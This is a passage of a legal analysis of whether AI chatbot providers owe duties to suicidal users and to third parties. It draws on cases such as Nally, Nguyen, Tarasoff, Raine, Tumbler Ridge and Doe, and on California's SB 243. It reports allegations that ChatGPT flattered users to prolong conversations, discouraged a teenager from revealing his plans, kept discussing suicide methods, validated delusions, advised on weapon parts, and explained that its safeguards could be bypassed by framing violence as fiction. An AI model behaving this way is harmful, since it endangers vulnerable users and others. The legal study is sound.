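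The Maryland judges emphasised that Nicole was a child and that her father was asking very little of the school. He argued that the counsellors should have told him, so that he could use his authority as a parent, not that they should have restrained her. Under the school's written policy, staff were already supposed to share suicidal plans with parents, even if this meant breaking a confidence. The judges also rejected the idea that every adolescent's suicide is a knowing and voluntary act that excuses everyone else. They revived the father's claim but left open whether the counsellors had been negligent.

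In *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2018) recognised a limited duty on universities to protect students from suicide. Han Nguyen, a 25-year-old doctoral student, killed himself minutes after a professor phoned him to criticise an email he had sent. The court held that a university must take reasonable measures to protect a student if it actually knows that the student has attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before enrolling, or has stated plans or intentions to do so. General talk of suicidal thoughts does not create this duty. The court cited a 2017 survey in which about one student in ten had seriously considered suicide in the previous year.

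Once the duty arises, the university must follow its suicide-prevention protocol. If it has none, staff must arrange clinical help or, if the student refuses it, notify his emergency contact. In an emergency, they must call the police or medical services. The university owed Nguyen no such duty because his known attempts had occurred more than a year before he enrolled, and he had told no one there of any plan to kill himself.

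### Which of these does a companion chatbot resemble?

Whether a provider must protect a user at risk of suicide depends largely on what it knows. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of their son Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Adam killed himself in April 2025, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit over the suicide of a man who used the company's Gemini chatbot, his account was flagged 38 times in five weeks, according to the complaint.

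These numbers may not prove the actual knowledge that *Nguyen* requires. In *Nguyen* the duty began when a university employee learned of the danger, but no employee at an AI company may ever have seen the flag, which can record anything from a passing remark to a detailed plan. Still, it would be odd if a company could build software to detect suicidal users, act on none of its warnings, and then claim it did not know because no human had read them. A court could sensibly treat a high-confidence flag for a stated plan as notice to the company. Treating every flag that way would give companies a reason to stop trying to detect suicidal users. Even if a company had notice, a plaintiff in California would still have to overcome *Nally*.

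If the allegations are true, dependence is stronger in the chatbot cases than in *Nally*. By March 2025 Adam was allegedly spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT. The Raines say that it presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, and that when he considered leaving out a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, it urged him not to. This allegation closely fits one of the factors in *Nguyen*, which is whether the person's reliance on the defendant kept others from helping. Emotional attachment alone is weaker evidence, because many people are attached to things whose makers have no responsibility for their safety.

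Like the counsellors in *Eisel*, a provider cannot physically restrain a user, but it can stop its product from discussing methods, refer the user to a crisis line, or have an employee review the conversation. The Raines point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. Contacting someone else is harder, because a provider may not know who a user's parents are or even whether the user is a child. A provider also serves far more people than a school does. Plaintiffs' lawyers in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), citing OpenAI, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in August 2025. At that scale, a duty to investigate every mention of death would produce a very large number of false alarms.

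Several of the reasons for the result in *Nally* do not apply to AI providers. The court wanted to protect "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships" and to avoid the theological questions that judging pastoral advice would raise. Adam's relationship with ChatGPT was commercial, since he paid a monthly fee. But the holding covers anyone who counsels people on "secular or spiritual matters" and is not a licensed therapist, and a lower court in California could not simply confine it to churches.

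The case for a special relationship is therefore strongest when a child tells a companion chatbot about a definite plan and the claim is brought outside California, or before a California court willing to distinguish *Nally*. The provider would have a modest duty to stop making things worse, direct the child to help, and perhaps alert a parent whose contact details it already has. The case is much weaker when an adult mentions dark thoughts to a general assistant while asking about something else. Under *Nguyen*, even a university would not have a duty in that situation.

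### Chatbots presented as therapists

A chatbot sold or labelled as a therapist invites comparison with *Bellah* and *Kockelman*. But the court in *Nally* defined "nontherapist counselors" as people other than licensed psychotherapists who counsel others about emotional and spiritual problems, and no chatbot has a licence. Read literally, the definition would give a company that offers therapy unlawfully more protection from liability than a psychiatrist has.

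The reasoning in *Nally* does not support that result. The senior pastor testified that his church was not paid for counselling and did not solicit it, and the court stressed that the pastors had never presented themselves as medical or psychiatric counsellors. A company that advertises its chatbot as a therapist does the opposite, and users may delay seeing a human therapist as a result. If courts accept the comparison between the chatbot and a human therapist, they will have to decide what competent treatment means for software. A psychiatrist's duty depends on professional standards, which experts explain to the jury, and chatbots have no settled equivalent.

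General assistants are harder to fit into this category. The Raines quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". They argue that the company practised psychology without a licence, because California defines psychotherapy to include using psychological methods to help people change their feelings, attitudes and behaviour. But friends also ask open-ended questions and express sympathy, so this argument could turn most supportive conversation into therapy. The Raines make the argument under California's Unfair Competition Law, not as the basis for a duty in negligence, and seek a refund of Adam's subscription and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT.

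The law should not treat a provider as a therapist just because a user treats its assistant as one. The argument for doing so is stronger if the company encouraged that use, or if the chatbot claimed clinical qualifications, as one character in *Garcia* allegedly did.

### The pending suits

The suits fall into three broad types. Some concern children who died. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced a suit over a 15-year-old, whom KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* identifies as Mathias Habib, from Lebanon. Others concern adults who died, and these raise the question of autonomy more sharply. In the third type, the plaintiffs are users who survived. For example, Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged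 him to attempt suicide.

Most of the claims against OpenAI rest on the product's design. The Raines' two negligence counts allege that the company owed "all foreseeable users" reasonable care in designing ChatGPT and owed users and their families adequate warnings. Neither count alleges a special relationship. The parents object to a memory feature that was on by default, imitations of human empathy, and flattering replies that kept the conversation going. They also allege that OpenAI tested the model, GPT-4o, mainly on single questions. It scored 100% on one self-harm measure in that format, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. This evidence supports a claim that OpenAI created a risk, which would avoid *Nally*.

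The Raines still have to prove causation. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around the safeguards. OpenAI had been more conciliatory in public after the suit was filed. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes a company statement acknowledging that OpenAI's systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations".

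OpenAI's answer mostly addresses causation and fault, and it does little to show that the company owed Adam no duty. Foreseeable misuse can be something a careful designer should guard against. The repeated referrals could help OpenAI show that it took reasonable care, but they would help less if a jury found, as the Raines allege, that ChatGPT gave crisis resources and then kept discussing suicide methods.

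On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the petition, and the Raines opposed it. Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* reports that the Judicial Council then ordered coordination in San Francisco. The proceeding is called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Coordination puts related suits from different counties before one judge so that they can share evidence and avoid conflicting rulings. The suits do not become a class action, and each plaintiff must still prove their own case.

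The original petition covered eight of the twelve suits. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that five of the eight were over deaths. Those who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The lawyers' memorandum describes all eight as cases about unsafe design, inadequate testing and missing warnings. It does not present a special relationship as their common theory.

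Murphy's order also suspended further challenges to the complaints until a coordination trial judge took over, which delayed any ruling on duty. On December 1, 2026, KQED reported that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. More suits have been filed in the meantime, including three by Tech Justice Law in October. Their claims include negligence, product liability, invasion of privacy, manslaughter, wrongful death and deliberate encouragement of suicide (Gibson, 2026, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*). An appeal in the coordinated cases would go to California's First Appellate District.

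### What the statutes require

Legislatures have begun to impose specific duties without waiting for the courts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as well as some video-game characters and voice-controlled devices. A general assistant could meet the definition even if its provider does not call it a companion, because the definition depends on what the system can do.

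Under section 22602 of California's Business and Professions Code, an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. These requirements protect adults as well as children. Anyone who suffers an injury in fact because of a violation may sue for an injunction, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and legal fees.

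New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers operators of AI companions. It defines these as systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, including by referring the user to crisis services. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, by seeking an injunction and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a bereaved family cannot sue under it.

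A family might still use a statute in an ordinary negligence claim, through negligence per se. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant failed to use due care if its violation of a law injured someone the law was meant to protect, in a way the law was meant to prevent. SB 243 fits this well when a user dies after an operator has failed to maintain the protocol it requires. But the presumption covers only breach, and California courts generally still require another source for the duty. The Raines also cannot use SB 243 this way, because Adam died before it took effect.

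Four of the eight suits in the original petition base a claim of negligence per se on an older law, section 401(a) of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The word "deliberately" is a serious difficulty for these claims, because a company can know that its product sometimes gives dangerous answers without intending any particular user to die.

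The new laws could indirectly influence the common law. Maryland's statute on suicide prevention in schools gave families no right to sue, but the judges in *Eisel* treated it as evidence of a public policy that supported a duty. In *Nally*, the justices noted that California's legislature had never required anyone to act to prevent the suicide of a person outside a hospital's care. SB 243 weakens that part of *Nally*'s reasoning for companion chatbots.

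A legislature that requires a protocol and a referral has not necessarily decided that companies must monitor every user, telephone parents or call an ambulance. It may have chosen a narrow duty because a broader one would cost too much or intrude too far on privacy. A clause in SB 243 adds the statute's duties to those under other law, so an operator that complies with the statute can still face a negligence claim. The clause preserves any existing common-law duties but does not create new ones.

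## Must an AI provider act when a user may harm someone else?

When a user attacks someone, the victim usually has no relationship with the AI provider. A victim who argues that the provider should have called the police must therefore rely on the provider's relationship with the user, as Tatiana Tarasoff's parents relied on the therapists' relationship with Poddar. The victim can also argue that the product made the user more dangerous, a claim that requires no special relationship. Plaintiffs are making both arguments in the suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

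### The Tumbler Ridge suits

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had been writing about gun violence. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), the company considered reporting her to the police but decided she had no imminent, credible plan to hurt others. It banned the account, and she opened another. On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

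Victims' families filed seven suits against OpenAI in April, and survivors filed thirty more in early September (The New York Times, 2026). British Columbia sued on September 21. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general at the time, said the company had refused to give the government the shooter's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The plaintiffs sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

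Their main complaint is that OpenAI did not tell the police. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* summarises the province's allegation that staff flagged the conversations as dangerous and recommended notifying the police, but that the company's leaders refused. This claim alleges nonfeasance, so it requires a special relationship between OpenAI and Van Rootselaar.

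The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, and they say an update to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for her to obtain. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes two articles in *Mother Jones*. The magazine reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer, advised her on improving it, and told her she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If a jury believed this, the claim would be about OpenAI's own conduct, and the company could not compare itself to the website in *Dyroff*, which only carried a drug dealer's message. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the advice contributed to the deaths.

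OpenAI first argues that the cases belong in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the shooting involves British Columbia's police, schools, mental-health services and gun laws, and that the witnesses and records are there. If OpenAI wins on this point, the suits will produce no American ruling on duty. Otherwise, the court may still have to choose between California and British Columbia law.

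OpenAI also denies that it owed a duty. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises the company's unredacted motion to dismiss, which became public on December 7. OpenAI argues that a chatbot developer does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient explicitly threatens a particular target. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It adds that she disliked the updated model because it kept redirecting her, said she would switch to another AI tool, and then reduced her use of ChatGPT by over 90%.

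As in *Raine*, these figures are more relevant to whether OpenAI took care than to whether it had a duty to. They may even help the plaintiffs, because a user whose requests are refused 1,800 times has given the company many warnings. OpenAI can reply that the refusals were automatic and that employees may not have seen them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police, but an apology does not create a legal duty.

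The motions to dismiss were still pending in early December 2026. The federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had ruled only on whether the public could read the conversations.

### Florida State, Adams and Doe

Before the September filings, NPR had counted more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Three of the disputes over violence differ from Tumbler Ridge in ways that bear on whether a provider owes a duty.

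One lawsuit concerns the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Lack of knowledge is a good defense to a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, but a weaker one under Florida's zone-of-risk test. Judge Conway applied that test in *Garcia* without asking whether anyone at Character Technologies knew that Sewell Setzer was about to die. Still, the risk that a chatbot will hurt the child using it is easier to foresee than the risk that it will help cause a mass shooting.

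The suits over the death of Suzanne Adams depend even less on what OpenAI knew. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his paranoid delusions and led him to see her as an enemy. On this theory, OpenAI was at fault for designing a product that validates users' delusions, and it could be liable even if no employee read his conversations. Like the driver killed in *Weirum*, Adams was harmed by someone the defendant had communicated with. But the radio station in that case urged its listeners to race, so the estate will have to show that ChatGPT did something comparable or persuade a court that validating a delusion is enough.

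*Doe v. OpenAI* is the case in which the company allegedly knew the most. The anonymous plaintiff says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce dozens of mock-clinical reports about her, which he used to harass her. One report gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. *Complaint*, by her lawyer (Moghaddas, 2026), alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's safety system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. It alleges that an employee reviewed the account the next day, decided that the deactivation was a mistake, and restored his access. The account allegedly contained the names of people he was stalking and a conversation titled "Violence list expansion".

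In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. When Doe sued in April, he was about to be released, and *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (Moghaddas, 2026) sought a temporary restraining order against OpenAI. Doe doesn't have the man's chat logs. She bases her allegations on reports and emails he sent, what he told her about the conversations, and changes in his behaviour.

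The first claim in her complaint is negligent entrustment. Under §390 of the Second Restatement, a person who supplies a chattel to someone he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously can be liable for the physical harm that results. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. The lender commits misfeasance by handing over the keys, so an injured pedestrian need not prove that the lender had a §315 relationship with the driver. The lender also need not have been present when the car hit someone, although §318 would require that.

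Negligent entrustment fits Doe's allegations better than *Tarasoff* does, because OpenAI arguably entrusted ChatGPT to the user again when it restored his account. But access to an online service may not count as a chattel, and §390 covers physical harm, whereas Doe's alleged injuries are mainly fear, panic attacks and the disruption of her life. She must also show that his use of ChatGPT caused her injuries. This is easy for the reports but harder for his death threats, which he could have made without ChatGPT.

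Negligent entrustment would help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs less because OpenAI took away Van Rootselaar's access. The plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that the second account was hers.

### Lior's limited duty

Lior argues that courts should recognise a narrow version of the *Tarasoff* duty for AI companies, limited to conversations that a company's automated systems have already flagged as dangerous. The company might then have to restrict the user's access or, in extreme cases, alert the authorities or an emergency contact the user had named. She regards OpenAI's handling of Van Rootselaar as a relatively straightforward case because software flagged the account and people then reviewed it.

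She gives two main reasons. First, the duty would conflict less with an AI company's role than with a therapist's, because a therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional promise of confidentiality and AI companies have made weaker promises. Second, a negligence claim about what a company did after a warning would avoid part of the dispute over whether software is a product and whether a particular model is defective.

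The first reason can count against her. In *Tarasoff*, the court found a special relationship largely because therapy is a close professional relationship, partly because it is confidential. If users have only a loose commercial connection with a chatbot company, warning others about them is less of a betrayal, but the company also looks less like a therapist and more like a telephone company. She therefore needs another basis for the relationship, most likely that the company chose to monitor its users for danger and learned something specific about one of them. In *Nally*, however, the California Supreme Court held that knowledge alone is not enough.

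AI companies also lack a therapist's training. Lior concedes that even psychotherapists have trouble predicting violence, and asks how moderators could do better. One reply is to impose a duty only when the company has actually concluded that a user is dangerous, a limit Justice Mosk proposed in *Tarasoff*. Nobody would then have to decide what a competent moderator should have predicted. Under this rule, the Tumbler Ridge cases would depend largely on what OpenAI concluded, which is disputed. If staff found a credible threat and executives overruled them, as British Columbia alleges, OpenAI's position resembles that of Moore's superior, who stopped the effort to confine Poddar. If the company honestly concluded that there was no such threat, it had no duty under this rule.

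Control is a harder problem if courts follow *Regents* and require that the provider be able to control the dangerous person. A provider can close an account, but Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening another. A ban can even reduce the provider's influence, because the provider can no longer see what the person is planning. Lior's best answer is that Moore had little control over Poddar either, but a court that takes *Regents* literally would probably reject that argument.

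Developers of downloadable models have even less control. Once someone runs a model on a private computer, the developer usually cannot read the conversations, close an account or force an update. A duty triggered by knowledge of a danger would rarely apply to that developer, though it could apply to another company that offers the same model as an online service. The developer could still be liable for choices made before release, such as weak safeguards. Downloadable models also limit what a duty on OpenAI could achieve, because a ChatGPT user who expects to be reported to the police can switch to a model that nobody monitors.

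Under *Thompson* and California's statute on therapists, the victim must be identifiable. The people allegedly named in the *Doe* logs would meet that requirement. Whether Van Rootselaar's victims would meet it depends on what she wrote. A threat against a particular school would make a much stronger case than general talk about shooting people. A company can call the police without knowing who the victim will be, but a court would need a good reason to impose a wider duty on a software company than California's legislature has left on psychotherapists.

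### False alarms

Scale makes prediction much harder for a chatbot company than for a clinic. In an illustration with invented numbers, a service has one billion users, and one in a million, or 1,000 people, are dangerous. Its detector flags 99% of the dangerous users (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.9% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

The detector flags 990 dangerous users and misses ten. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,999,000 harmless users, or about one million people, so only about one flag in 1,000 is right, even though the detector is far more accurate than anyone should expect a predictor of human violence to be. A company that reported every flag would report about a million harmless people to the police in order to find 990 dangerous ones. Justice Clark's objection to *Tarasoff* applies here on a much larger scale.

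A duty could instead begin only once human reviewers judge a threat credible. Suppose reviewers in the same example clear 99% of the harmless users and none of the dangerous ones. About 10,000 harmless users would remain flagged along with the 990 dangerous ones, so roughly one report in eleven would be right. That might justify a discreet inquiry in some cases, but hardly an armed visit in all of them. Reviewers would usually need evidence beyond a detector's score, such as a named target, a date or a weapon, to judge a threat credible.

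OpenAI already filters heavily. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging the figure (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Without knowing how many accounts staff reviewed, or how many of the people they reported were dangerous, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

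The figure of 200 weakens the argument that reporting is impossible at this scale. But the number could rise under a legal duty, because companies that faced lawsuits for failing to report, and few for reporting too much, would have a strong reason to report more.

### Privacy and the police

A mistaken report can send police to someone who was venting or writing fiction, and even a well-founded one exposes a conversation the user thought was private. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling the company's chatbot, Claude, about violent ideas. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, an October 2026 study of referral policies at major American AI companies, uses her case as an example. It records that the report followed automated monitoring and human review,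 and distinguishes an arrest or charge from a conviction. The study judges the policies by contextual integrity, the idea that information should be shared only in ways that respect the norms of the setting where it was disclosed. By that standard, Lior's point about weak confidentiality is incomplete, because users may reasonably expect privacy that a company's terms never promised.

Federal law may also restrict what companies can disclose. The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits certain providers from revealing the contents of users' electronic communications. OpenAI relied on the Act when it asked Corley to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed. On December 3, 2026, she ruled that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She also rejected OpenAI's arguments based on Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, noting that neither the police nor the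 province had asked for secrecy. She allowed only narrow portions to be redacted, including advice about weapons and explosives.

Her ruling rests on OpenAI's failure to make its case, so it does not establish that the Act leaves chatbot conversations unprotected. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that the Act does protect them, and that the government needs a warrant to obtain users' prompts and a model's responses. Even if that is right, the Act lets a provider voluntarily give information to the authorities when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. A duty limited to imminent threats could fit within that exception, but a duty to report someone who seems dangerous and has no immediate plan might not. OpenAI says that is how it saw Van Rootselaar in June 2025.

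Lior also warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to spy on users and pass what they find to governments, possibly in breach of the Fourth Amendment. The amendment restricts government searches, not searches by private companies acting on their own. But if the law compelled a company to search every conversation for the police, a court might treat the company as the government's agent. The duty Lior proposes would avoid most of this problem because it covers only material that a company has already flagged.

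She acknowledges that this limit lets a company reduce its liability by looking for fewer threats, because liability depends on knowing about them. She expects courts to reject wilful blindness, but it is difficult to penalise a company for not looking without in effect requiring it to look. A rule that depends on human review is especially easy to avoid, since a company could employ fewer reviewers. Public pressure and the risk of product liability suits give companies some reason to keep monitoring, though perhaps not enough.

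A statute could deal with this better than a court. NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes that chatbot providers maintain, publish and follow a policy on violent threats, without a general duty to monitor. Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the police, and providers would have discretion over conversations that are worrying but not clearly illegal. Providers might instead direct users in crisis to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. A company could not then escape responsibility merely by having no procedure, but it might still write a policy that covers very little.
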